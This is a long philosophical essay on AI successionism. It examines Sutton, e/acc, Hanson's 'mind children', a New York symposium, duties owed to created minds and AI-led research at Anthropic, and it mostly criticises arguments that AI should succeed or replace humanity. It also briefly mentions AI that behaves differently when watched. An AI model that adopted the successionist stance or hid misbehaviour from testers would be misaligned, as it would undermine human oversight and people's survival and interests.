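People can make some things true by deciding on them. A couple can become a child's parents by adopting the child, and a country can make a foreigner a citizen. Whether machines belong to "humanity" might be partly like this, since nothing in nature fixes exactly what the word covers. But calling a machine a daughter or being proud of it doesn't change whether it feels anything or whether it will kill people.

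Sutton's two options also combine the question of whether the machines are ours with the question of whether they are good. Patel illustrated the difference by pointing out that people who knew the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing power to them, even though the Nazis would be their own children. Someone could also decide that the machines are not "us" and still be delighted that they exist, just as they might be delighted to discover friendly aliens. So even if people can choose whom to count as family, that choice doesn't settle whether they should welcome what happens.

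Attitudes can also be mistaken. A father who is proud of his son's medical degree is mistaken if the son forged it, and deciding to stay proud doesn't change that. Pride is appropriate only if there is something good to be proud of and the proud person has some connection with it. Sutton's remark about choice assumes the first condition, which his opponents doubt.

In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But people who would object to being wiped out want themselves and their children to go on living, and few of them are thinking of their DNA.

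He was more cautious with Patel, saying that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. This is a substantial concession because, going by the Blue Rose survey, a succession that came soon would not be voluntary for most Americans.

### Pride in the inevitable

In the summary of his talk, Sutton describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concludes that people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. Courage makes sense when something is inevitable, but pride is harder to justify. If superintelligence was going to arrive whatever people did, humanity seems to be merely where it happened, which weakens the claim that the future is a human achievement.

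One reply is that people deserve credit even for what was bound to happen. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently in the late seventeenth century, which suggests that someone else would have invented it if neither had lived. Both still deserve credit because they did the work deliberately and by their own ability.

The reply seems right, although the comparison with Newton isn't exact. Newton could have become a farmer and left calculus to Leibniz, whereas on Sutton's view humanity as a whole had no alternative. But a scientific community that builds a mind after decades of deliberate effort has achieved something, unlike the sun when it rises, even if some such community was always going to appear.

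Accepting the reply has two consequences that successionists may not like. First, if the builders of superintelligence can be proud of it even though it was inevitable, they are also responsible for the harm it does, just as an arms dealer is responsible for selling guns even if someone else would have sold them. Second, the reply covers only what people do on purpose. It may apply to building the machines, but in Ball's story nobody decides to give up control of the economy. Many owners each make a sensible decision about their own company, and together they produce a result that none of them chose, so they have no reason to be proud of it.

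A second reply is that only succession in general is inevitable, and that people can still affect which successors arise. Sutton agrees that the outcome could be good or bad. Unlike calculus, which would have been largely the same mathematics whoever discovered it, artificial minds might differ a great deal depending on who made them and how. Their makers could therefore take pride in having produced these successors and not worse ones.

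This is the better reply, but it conflicts with Sutton's other advice. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants, and that people should mostly work toward local goals, such as their own families' goals. Patel suggested that people could at least give AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, but Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. If humanity's contribution lies in which successors it produces, however, people have to care about that and try to influence it. They can claim less credit for how their successors turn out if they make less effort to shape them.

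### Effective accelerationism

The physicist Guillaume Verdon started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 under the pseudonym Based Beff Jezos. Its supporters want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Their argument resembles Sutton's account of cosmic stages, but it appeals to thermodynamics and relies little on the idea of AI as humanity's offspring.

Verdon's "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", which *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes, begins with the origin of life. Following the physicist Jeremy England, he writes that matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings in ways that help it persist and replicate, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. He concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). One goal of e/acc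 is to help accelerate this process.

The physics he cites isn't enough to support his argument. He relies on a theorem associated with Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, which compares the probability that a process runs forward with the probability that it runs in reverse. In its simplest form, the first probability divided by the second is e^σ, where σ is the entropy that the forward process produces, in suitable units. A process that produces a lot of entropy therefore almost never runs in reverse, which is why eggs don't unscramble. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reversal, not with other possible futures, so it doesn't show that the universe favours whichever future uses the most energy. England's idea goes further, but it is a hypothesis about how matter can organise itself when it is continually supplied with energy.

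Even if Verdon were right about the physics, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy very quickly, and people are right to put it out. Verdon's argument also has the same tension as Sutton's. If physics strongly favours these futures, they don't depend on people's help, and if they do depend on it, people can reasonably ask whether to give it.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes Verdon calling e/acc a "meta-religion" and writing that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The second remark doesn't strictly commit him to replacing anyone, since someone who doesn't care whether minds run on cells or silicon has no reason to prefer silicon. But such a person also wouldn't have grounds to object if biological minds disappeared, provided enough intelligence remained.

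The movement has some prominent admirers. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. It is hard to tell how much of the philosophy these admirers accept, and many may simply want less regulation and faster technology. Sam Altman once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which reads more like a joke between competitors than a statement of philosophy.

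### The New York symposium

Sigal Samuel's Vox article also describes an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Samuel could attend only if she agreed not to name anyone except the keynote speakers.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that allows humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave and said that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it for now, and asked whether AI might carry it further. The audience applauded loudly.

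Afterward, Samuel joined a couple of dozen of the attendees for drinks on a hotel balcony and found that they wanted different things. Some hoped that people would live much longer, improve their brains and eventually upload their minds. Others wanted descendants who were no longer human. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then control both its own evolution and theirs, and he accepted that only a select group of humans would survive. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

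The researcher's remark is a short version of Moravec's argument from culture, and it has the same weakness, because a machine can store a culture without living by it.

### How common is the view?

Samuel writes that the successionist view is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence is that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with people from think tanks that shape American policy. But people could attend without holding the view, as Carson did. Faggella's joke about the only room in the country also suggests that the view is rare elsewhere.

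Other accounts differ, partly because they are about different views. *why i am not a successionist* reports the impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacing humanity with a sufficiently good and capable AI. Rudolf Laine thinks successionists are still few, though growing in influence. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* covers David A. Price's Wall Street Journal essay. Landymore's headline says that industry figures hope for this outcome, but the article makes the milder claim that some are "pretty okay" with it.

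A dispute in November 2026 shows how easily people confuse the positions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported from unnamed sources that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. This is handover, which doesn't involve anyone's extinction or replacement. A company spokesperson answered that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive cars or design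 cancer drugs with less supervision.

Ball told Mills that the belief in a coming loss of human primacy was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that people don't always think the loss is good. In his essay, the consensus is only that this loss is inevitable or very hard to avoid, and he says he despises it. His impression may be accurate, but he works for one of Anthropic's main competitors, and Amodei accused rival executives of using talk of human agency to position themselves commercially and politically.

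None of these accounts gives a figure for how many AI researchers hold the view. They show that some people at leading companies do, and that many more discuss it. A useful survey would need to ask separately whether AI will take control, whether that would be good for humans, and whether it would be acceptable for humans to disappear, because someone could easily answer yes to the first question and no to the others.

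Even a view held by only twenty people would be important if they were in charge of training a superintelligence. Qureshi summarises an interview in which the writer Jasmine Sun points out that very few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs could affect decisions for all of civilisation.

### Why does the view appeal to people?

In his October 2025 essay, Jan Kulveit explains the appeal of successionism psychologically. Many people who build AI know the arguments that AI might be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will make their own abilities obsolete, frightened of extinction, anxious not to end up on the wrong side of history, and used to thinking of technological progress as beneficial. Successionism relieves the discomfort of these conflicting thoughts by letting the builders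 see themselves as heroes on the winning side and believe that the future will be good.

Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI, and to grow as the technology approaches. The researcher on the hotel balcony fits this well, but Moravec doesn't, since he was already predicting humanity's artificial heirs in 1978, when his robot could barely cross a room. Kulveit also acknowledges other ways to relieve the discomfort, such as believing that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first. So his account may explain why AI developers want some comforting belief, but not why a particular person adopts this one.

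Laine looks more at culture. He suggests that human life looks broken in San Francisco, with homeless people on the streets and an incapable local government, while the driverless cars gleam. Modern institutions also teach people to trust procedures more than anyone's judgment, and obeying a machine takes this one step further. He gives most weight to a feeling, common among people who are good at mathematics, that a purer and more orderly world lies behind the messy human one. He also thinks successionism borrows from the admirable tradition of extending moral concern to more and more beings.

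The love of abstraction fits Sutton, who invites people to take the point of view of the universe. The other parts fit less well. Sutton lives in Edmonton, and an excessive trust in procedure can hardly explain his views or those of Verdon's followers, since they all dislike central control imposed in the name of safety. Such trust might better explain the appeal of handover.

Neither explanation shows that successionism is false, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. Laine writes that having a history doesn't discredit an idea. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he sets aside the question of whether it is true for most of his essay and lists some arguments against it at the end.

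If many AI researchers accept successionism because it comforts them, their agreement is little evidence that it is true, even though they are clever and well-informed. But explaining their belief this way doesn't affect an argument like Sutton's, which anyone can check step by step. The same applies to the other side, because the belief that humans should stay in charge also comforts humans and makes heroes of the people who defend it.

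## In what sense could an artificial mind be humanity's child?

Sutton treats calling artificial minds our offspring as a choice, but the economist Robin Hanson thinks they are our offspring as a matter of fact. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he wrote that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", and that people who instinctively want to fight such beings because they are strange are making "a huge evolutionary mistake". On his account, evolved creatures are habitually wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people who fear AI as they would fear an alien invasion are mistaking descendants for rivals.

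Critics replied that AIs have no DNA and don't belong to the human species, so they can be descendants only figuratively. Hanson answers in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means the word literally, as a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection, which includes evolution by DNA as one special case.

### Pebbles, viruses and novels

The general theory covers anything that tends to cause later things like itself, which then have the same tendency. Such things spread wherever they can, and the later ones are descendants of the earlier ones. Genes work like this, and so does a bread recipe that one baker copies from another. The second baker now behaves more like the first, so he counts as the first baker's descendant, even if the two are unrelated and the same age. Hanson believes human evolution has worked mostly through cultural copying for hundreds of thousands of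 years, a view close to Moravec's.

His definition covers some odd cases. If you kick some pebbles and they knock others in a similar direction, he would count those pebbles as your descendants. They aren't worth much to you, because they have hardly any of your features and friction soon stops them, ending the line much as infertility does for a mule. An avalanche or a nuclear explosion lasts longer but also ends. A computer virus that copies itself will probably die out too, although one that can vary its copies might last much longer. A novel shares some features with its author, and if other writers imitate it, those writers and their books are also the author's descendants. But novels depend on people to reproduce far more than the reverse.

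With so many descendants around, Hanson needs a way to decide which ones to favour. He picks out those that:

- inherit more of your features,
- most need your support,
- do the least harm to your other descendants,
- seem likely to reproduce and spread in a wide range of circumstances.

He thinks advanced AIs will meet these standards unusually well. They already absorb as much human culture as they can, and he expects that capacity to grow. They will also take on human behaviour and often human-like bodies, though without the DNA that encodes these in us.

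But early AIs meet Hanson's criteria best. Today's systems can't run unless people supply the electricity and repair the data centres. A superintelligence that could look after itself wouldn't need human support, and if it pushed aside the human children of the next century, it would do badly on the criterion of harm to other descendants. So the criteria may give people a reason to help early AIs, but much less reason to step aside for a self-sufficient superintelligence.

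The wide definition also weakens his contrast between descendants and rivals. If the baker who copied the recipe opens a shop across the street, he is both a descendant and a rival. An AI that learned everything it knew from humans could still compete with them for land and energy. Human generations mostly avoid this competition because the old die as the young take over. A commenter in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* points out that humans may have different values from their ancestors but don't usually have both the power and the desire to exterminate them. An AI might have both while its human "ancestors" were still in their twenties.

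### Does the word give anyone a reason to care?

Hanson's readers made two main objections. One, in a comment on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, is that very few evolutionary biologists would accept his usage, because in their field a descendant is a biological offspring, or an offspring's offspring, and so on. This is probably right about biologists, but other fields use the word differently. Linguists, for example, call French a descendant of Latin. Hanson can use the word in a similar way because he explains what he means by it.

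The more serious objection is that he never shows why people should care about having AI descendants. Instinct and tradition have led people to care about their biological descendants, but not about AI ones. Calling both "descendants" doesn't give people a reason to care about both. Another comment adds that people rarely value descendants just for being descendants. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of what humans have in common, such as the capacity for human-like experience.

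Hanson's own examples support these readers. He counts a pebble you have kicked as a descendant but doesn't ask you to value it, so even he doesn't think being a descendant is enough. In his account, a descendant's value to you depends largely on how far it promotes your "influence on the universe". By that measure, a computer virus that kept mutating forever would be a good heir, and a daughter who never had children would be a disappointing one. Few parents think like that. Hanson writes that natural selection doesn't "approve" of people favouring their own generation, but selection is a process that can't approve or disapprove of anything. It helps explain why parents dote on their children, without implying that a couple who use contraception are making a mistake.

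His argument has some force against the comparison with aliens. An alien civilisation would have developed without us, whereas people decide how to build AI systems and what to build them from. A commenter also objects that AIs will think so differently from us that they "might as well be alien invaders". That could be true of some machines but not others, depending on what they inherit from us.

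### Chimpanzees and llamas

In an essay against successionism, Nina Panickssery compares two ways chimpanzees might give rise to something greater than themselves. In one, they gradually evolve into humans, with each generation approving of the next. In the other, they raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Panickssery accepts the evolution but rejects the takeover, even though the llamas are good and wouldn't have existed without the chimpanzees.

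The llama story is hard to draw a conclusion from because it changes more than one thing at once. Sterilising the chimpanzees would be wrong even if their own clever grandchildren did it, so part of the horror doesn't depend on the successors being llamas. If the llamas instead sterilised nobody and simply ended up running the planet while the chimpanzees carried on in the forest, the chimpanzees might still have reason to regret that the future belonged to someone else, but they would have much less to complain about.

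The llamas also got very little from the chimpanzees, who may have bred them but didn't teach them anything. An AI that has learned from human writing has much more in common with its makers, and we can't judge from a story about llamas how much that matters.

Panickssery might accept a future in which her family moved into a computer and then evolved at enormous speed, provided that the simulation was faithful and everyone along the way really lived. She is unsure about a case that involves no reproduction, in which she edits her own genes one by one until she becomes her own remote descendant, but she leans towards yes if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. She seems to care that the change is gradual, that the people it affects agree to it, and that nobody's life counts merely as a step towards someone else's. She values her children whether or not they produce grandchildren,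 which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's way of ranking descendants.

### Four parts of parenthood

Parents usually cause a child to exist, pass on genes and culture, bring the child up, and have a relationship with the child that normally continues into adulthood. Because these four things nearly always come together, people use one word for all of them, so someone who calls a machine our child can easily suggest all four after showing only one.

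The table separates them in six cases, based on the relationship between the newcomer and whoever might claim to be its parent. For a distant descendant, the possible parent is one particular ancestor; for an adopted child, the adoptive parents; for an uploaded human, the person whose brain was the model; and for the machines, humans in general.

| Case | Causal origin | Inherited content | Upbringing | Continuing relationship |
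|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descendant ten generations on | Yes | Very little | No | No |
| Adopted child | No | Yes, through learning | Yes | Yes |
| Uploaded human | Yes | Nearly everything | Already complete | Possible, with family and friends |
| System trained on human writing | Yes | A great deal | Partly, through later training | Possible |
| Agent that learns only from its own experience | Yes | Little | Partly, through its rewards and surroundings | Possible |
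| Machine with an arbitrary goal | Yes | Perhaps knowledge, but not values | None that worked | Unlikely |

The distant descendant scores low on inherited content because each generation halves the average share of DNA that comes from a given ancestor. After ten generations the share is about a thousandth, and the culture will have changed too. Many people still like the idea of having descendants in three hundred years, so causal origin matters to them.

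But it can't be most of what matters about having a child. The adopted child is the only case in the table that lacks it, and is also the clearest case of somebody's child. The paperclip maximiser has it in full. A defender of the mind-children reply could point out that adoptive parents adopt members of their own species, whose existence humans did cause. That is true, and humanity as a whole has not yet adopted anyone. Still, adoption shows that upbringing and a relationship can make someone a son or daughter without ancestry. The same might be possible with a machine, but then its human origin wouldn't be what made it our child.

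An uploaded human, by contrast, inherits too much to be called a child, since it is either the same person in a new form or a copy of them.

The machine with an arbitrary goal also shows that a being can inherit our knowledge without inheriting our aims. It might care only about paperclips even if it had read every book in the world and could explain what Tolstoy thought about marriage.

### Does humanity live on in the training text?

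The researcher on the hotel balcony told Samuel that the human spirit would survive in AI systems because they had learned from human writing. This is the best argument that today's machines inherit something substantial. A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. To do this well, it has to pick up grammar, facts, jokes and styles of argument. Unlike a library, it can then use them to write new text.

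An AI trained on human writing inherits unevenly from humanity. Most people who ever lived wrote nothing down, and much of what parents teach, such as how to calm a frightened toddler, hardly appears in writing even now. The training text also contains everything from the Sermon on the Mount to instructions for torture, and a system that predicts text well has to be able to imitate both. Developers use further training to bring out one kind of character and discourage others, so which human traits the system displays depends a good deal on the choices of a few companies.

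Sutton's views pose a different problem for successionists who call AI humanity's child because it is trained on human text. He told Patel that language models only mimic people and have no real goals. He favours reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from their own experience. He admits that the success of language models surprised him, but he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He says AlphaZero improved on its predecessor because it "did not use human knowledge". He also looks forward to digital minds that learn about the world once and copy what they learned to the next mind, whereas a human child has to start from nothing. He thinks copying knowledge in this way would be much more important than learning from people.

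If Sutton is right about how the most capable minds will learn, the machines that inherit the future won't be the ones that learned from our books. A successionist who agrees with him loses most of the comfort of hoping that humanity will live on in its writing. Hanson has the same difficulty, because he relies on AIs inheriting our culture.

Sutton might answer that learning from experience makes a machine more like a child. When Patel suggested that children begin by imitating adults, Sutton flatly disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands about and find out what happens. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how people hand down skills. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to make the bait, find a seal and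 prepare the meat safely, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

Sutton may be right about infants, but this doesn't show that an agent that learns as a squirrel does is humanity's child, because it is as much like a young squirrel as a young human. A baby is human partly because of what it wants, such as warmth, company and its mother's face, and it gets those wants from its genes. For an artificial agent, Sutton told Patel, "the reward function is arbitrary". The agent could be rewarded for winning at chess or finding nuts. It inherits human aims only if somebody builds them in, and if nobody does, it may belong in the last row of the table.

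A mind learning from experience would not necessarily arrive at human values by itself. AlphaZero never saw a human game of chess, yet it came to play many of the openings that people had developed over centuries. But the rules of chess make some openings better than others for any player, and it is much less clear that the world makes kindness the best strategy for every sort of mind. Even if it did, the machine would resemble us without having inherited its values from us.

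Patel's view lies in between. He expects future systems to learn mostly from experience, but thinks that language models will provide the starting point. Sutton replied that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get locked into it, and then lose to people whose methods make better use of growing computing power. So far the most capable systems start from human text, which favours Patel's view. If he is right, the machines would begin with a real human inheritance, though no one knows how much of it would remain after years of learning from other things.

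### Good values without a life plan

Towards the end of the interview, Patel compared raising AIs to raising children. Parents can reasonably try to give their children sound values, he said, so that they behave decently if they become powerful. But it would be wrong for parents to decide that their son will be president, that their daughter will run Intel, and that together they will have some particular effect on the world. When Sutton doubted that there were any values everyone could agree on, Patel replied that this has never stopped people from educating their children. Parents who disagree about the foundations of morality can still teach a child to be honest and to refuse to take part in something harmful.

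Sutton conceded that people might teach general principles, but added that children will still develop values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

This is a sensible ideal, and it doesn't depend on the machines being our kin. Patel made this point earlier with the example of a future generation of Nazis, whom nobody should trust with power merely because they are family. If good values are what matter, people have the same reason to instil them in a machine whether or not they consider it their child.

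Raising a child is also easier in some ways. Parents start with a baby who already has a human nature, and teachers, friends and neighbours make up for some of the parents' mistakes. A child who turns out badly is one person among billions. An AI developer has to supply much more of the system's character and can run millions of copies of it, so one mistake in its upbringing can appear in every copy at once. Parents can let children find their own way partly because no child is strong enough to overpower everybody else.

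Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that people who create AI deserving the same moral consideration as humans should leave it free to explore values other than those they might impose. They especially worry that people will design such minds to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Moravec's contented robots in "disenfranchised bondage" come close to this. In *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences*, Chopra (2015) notes that parents interfere most when a child leaves the path they wanted, and he expects the makers of AI to feel the same temptation.

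This freedom seems right for a being with roughly human abilities, but it is much riskier for a superintelligence, because "other values" could include not valuing people. Someone who takes the parent analogy seriously must therefore shape the machine's values more firmly than it would be right to shape a child's, allow it a child's freedom and accept a danger no parent has faced, or not make it.

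### What makers owe the minds they make

Defenders of the mind-children reply usually talk about what the children will achieve, but philosophers have written more about what the parents owe them. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) consider "human-grade" AI, meaning a being that reasons like a human and can also feel joy and suffering. They argue that such a being deserves similar consideration to humans if it doesn't differ from them in any morally relevant way, and that people have extra duties to it because they made it.

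They begin with an argument for the opposite view, using a hypothetical case in which you build a human-grade robot for $1,000 and it costs $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, you would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription than keep the robot running. The robot protests, and you tell it that it owes its existence to you and should be grateful for the time it has had. Some people defend humane meat in the same way, arguing that a steer with a happy life on the hills would never have existed if the rancher hadn't planned to kill it.

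Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with the case of Ana and Vijay, who have a son and give him eight happy years. When he turns nine, they decide they would rather buy a boat. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They argue that he has nothing to resent, since they wouldn't have had him if they had known they would be paying for him until he was eighteen. This is obviously monstrous. Even if a child owes his existence to his parents, they aren't entitled to end his life. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that making a human-grade AI would be about as serious and irrevocable a decision as having a child.

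They also consider models other than parenthood. An employer's duties are usually too weak, although they might fit an AI that can already look after itself and willingly takes a job. Parenthood fits best when the AI couldn't survive without its maker and the maker shapes it as it grows, and less well if the AI has mature judgment from the start. A god's relation to its creatures may be the best comparison when the maker has profound control over the AI's nature and surroundings. Someone running a simulated world could send disasters or raise the dead, and even the makers of an AI in our own world might be able to set its normal level of happiness. Human parents can't do this, so they can't be to blame in the same way for a gloomy child.

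None of this supports giving way to the machines. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, suggest that the makers of artificial life may have duties like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet. Parents owe a child care and a fair start, but not control of the household, and an owner's duties to a pet don't include giving it control either. The duties also apply only to a being that exists and whose interests count, so choosing not to create an artificial mind wrongs no one, just as a couple wrongs no one by not having children.

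Human feelings are a poor guide to when the duties apply. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) objects that parents care for children out of a deep bodily impulse rather than principle. Things that look and act like us set off a similar impulse, so a robot with an expressive face and only four limbs would get more sympathy. Octopuses get little, despite being very intelligent. This is a fair account of why people might neglect an artificial mind, but it doesn't show that the neglect would be justified.

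Schwitzgebel and Garza would accept much of it. After watching Honda's small, big-eyed robot ASIMO dance at Disneyland, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, although he doesn't believe it feels any more than a laptop does. He and Garza recommend designing machines so that people's reactions match what the machines deserve. Until designers do that, a person's sense that a machine is or isn't like a child is weak evidence of what they owe it.

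### Anthropic's account of Claude

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values it wants its AI system, Claude, to have. The document compares creating Claude to raising a child or an animal, but gives two reasons why it is "also quite different". Anthropic has far more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it encourages. The second difference is important because few parents, even among the many who have put their children to work, have designed a child's personality to suit customers.

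The document takes a middle position on Claude's relation to humanity. It describes Claude as having emerged mostly from "a vast wealth of human experience" and as humanlike in many ways, but also as "a genuinely novel kind of entity" that is not human. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, refers to creating "non-human entities" whose abilities may come to exceed ours. This fits the table's fourth row fairly well, since Claude inherits a lot from humanity but is not claimed to be the same kind of being. The title of law professor Alan Rozenshtein's review of the document, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), combines the ideas of upbringing and alienness. Bringing up an alien is an odd idea but not a contradictory one, since upbringing doesn't require descent.

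Anthropic trains Claude on the document and means it partly to shape how Claude sees itself, so it is better evidence of what the company hopes for than of what Claude is. The company also writes that it doesn't know whether Claude has moral status.

Anthropic has nevertheless accepted some duties. It undertakes to explain its reasoning to Claude, to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and to keep the trained networks of retired models for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that from 12 November 2026 the company's usage policy also forbids prolonged and needless cruelty to its models. In return, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down, and promises it more autonomy as trust grows. Parents make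 a similar bargain with teenagers, but teenagers, unlike Claude, become legally independent at a fixed age, whether or not their parents think they are ready.

The constitution leaves open what Claude and Anthropic owe each other, and describes the relationship between Claude and humanity as "still being worked out". If Schwitzgebel and Garza are right, makers can't treat a being's existence as a debt it owes them, so humans couldn't demand that a superintelligence look after them simply because they had made it. Grown children often look after their elderly parents, but usually because of how the parents treated them and the years they spent together, so people who hope for the same from a machine would need to have done more than create it.

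## Would a superintelligence be humanity's achievement?

Few people would call conceiving a child an achievement, since it is easy for most couples, but many parents count the hard work of raising one well among the best things they have done. So even if artificial minds would be our descendants, the mind-children reply still needs an argument that making them would be an achievement.

### What counts as an achievement?

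The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory from her book *Achievement* (2015). An achievement consists of a difficult process and the product it competently causes. Climbing Everest qualifies, but taking a helicopter to the summit doesn't. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a man with one arm.

The competence condition excludes people who succeed while thoroughly confused. In 1669 the Hamburg alchemist Hennig Brand boiled down large quantities of urine, hoping to make gold, and discovered phosphorus. He worked hard and his product was valuable, but he had little idea what he was doing. Bradford allows for luck, and counts the development of penicillin as an achievement. Alexander Fleming didn't plan for mould to land in his dish, but he knew enough about bacteria to recognise its effect on them.

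In her book she says, roughly, that people are more competent the more justified true beliefs they have about how their activity produces its result. Competence can't require a complete theory, because one of her examples of an achievement is cultivating a bonsai, which people did for centuries without knowing what a cell was.

An achievement's product doesn't have to be valuable. Climbing Everest and running a record marathon are great achievements, though there is nothing especially good about being on a mountaintop or having crossed a finishing line. Bradford thinks they are good because they exercise two central human capacities, reason and the will. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) recounts her thought experiment about two novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual trouble with writer's block. Jones also loses his wife, his pet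 and his home, and suffers from depression throughout. Jones seems to have achieved more, so the value of his achievement can't lie only in the book.

It is less clear whether making something terrible counts as an achievement. Philosophical Disquisitions considers someone who devotes a lifetime to causing as much cancer as possible, and suggests that success would have some value as an achievement but that the harm would outweigh it. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm disagree in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020). In their view, an achievement deserves praise, so a serial killer who reaches his target has achieved nothing, and only good or neutral products count.

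The dispute is partly about whether the word "achievement" can apply to something terrible, and either answer is a problem for the mind-children reply. If it can, the paperclip maximiser might be one of humanity's greatest achievements. If it can't, we would need to know whether a superintelligence is terrible before we could know whether it is an achievement. Either way, calling it an achievement gives no independent reason to think it would be valuable.

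### Does anyone know how to make one?

Building a superintelligence would be difficult. Researchers have worked on artificial intelligence since the 1950s, at enormous expense, and nobody has built a superintelligence yet. It is harder to show that the builders would be competent, because the designers of today's neural networks don't understand what they make. Sutton claims that designers do, which would settle the matter if it were true.

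The developers can still be competent. They know which methods tend to produce more capable systems, much as a bonsai grower knows which cuts and wires will give a tree the shape she wants, even if she couldn't say how the tree makes wood.

But competence depends on what a company is trying to make. Several companies are competent to make systems that do mathematics better than last year's, since they have done so repeatedly and on purpose, but none has shown that it can make a mind that will treat people well when nobody can stop it. Developers test their systems and retrain the ones that misbehave, but they can't see everything inside a system, and it may behave differently when it is being watched.

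The mind-children reply depends on competence of this more demanding kind, because its defenders want people to take pride in worthy heirs, and a very capable machine could be a disaster. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence without knowing how to give it good values, and it turns out to be kind anyway. The company would deserve credit for the intelligence but almost none for the kindness, since it did not know how to produce it, just as Brand did not know how to make phosphorus before he first made some.

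### What is left for people when AI does the research?

The argument so far assumes that people do the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines regardless of quality.

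In September, Anthropic published a measure that covers more than code. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without any human involvement. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and reached level 5 on none of it. These are Anthropic's own figures, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of relying on AI systems to evaluate AI's work.

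An outside estimate followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though it was very uncertain about this share. Staff said that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it rarely worked alone.

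The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the pace of progress, not of all the progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1, it accounts for about 40% of the current pace. Even that figure doesn't measure how much credit people deserve, because all of the progress depends on the researchers and, at present, probably only some of it depends on AI.

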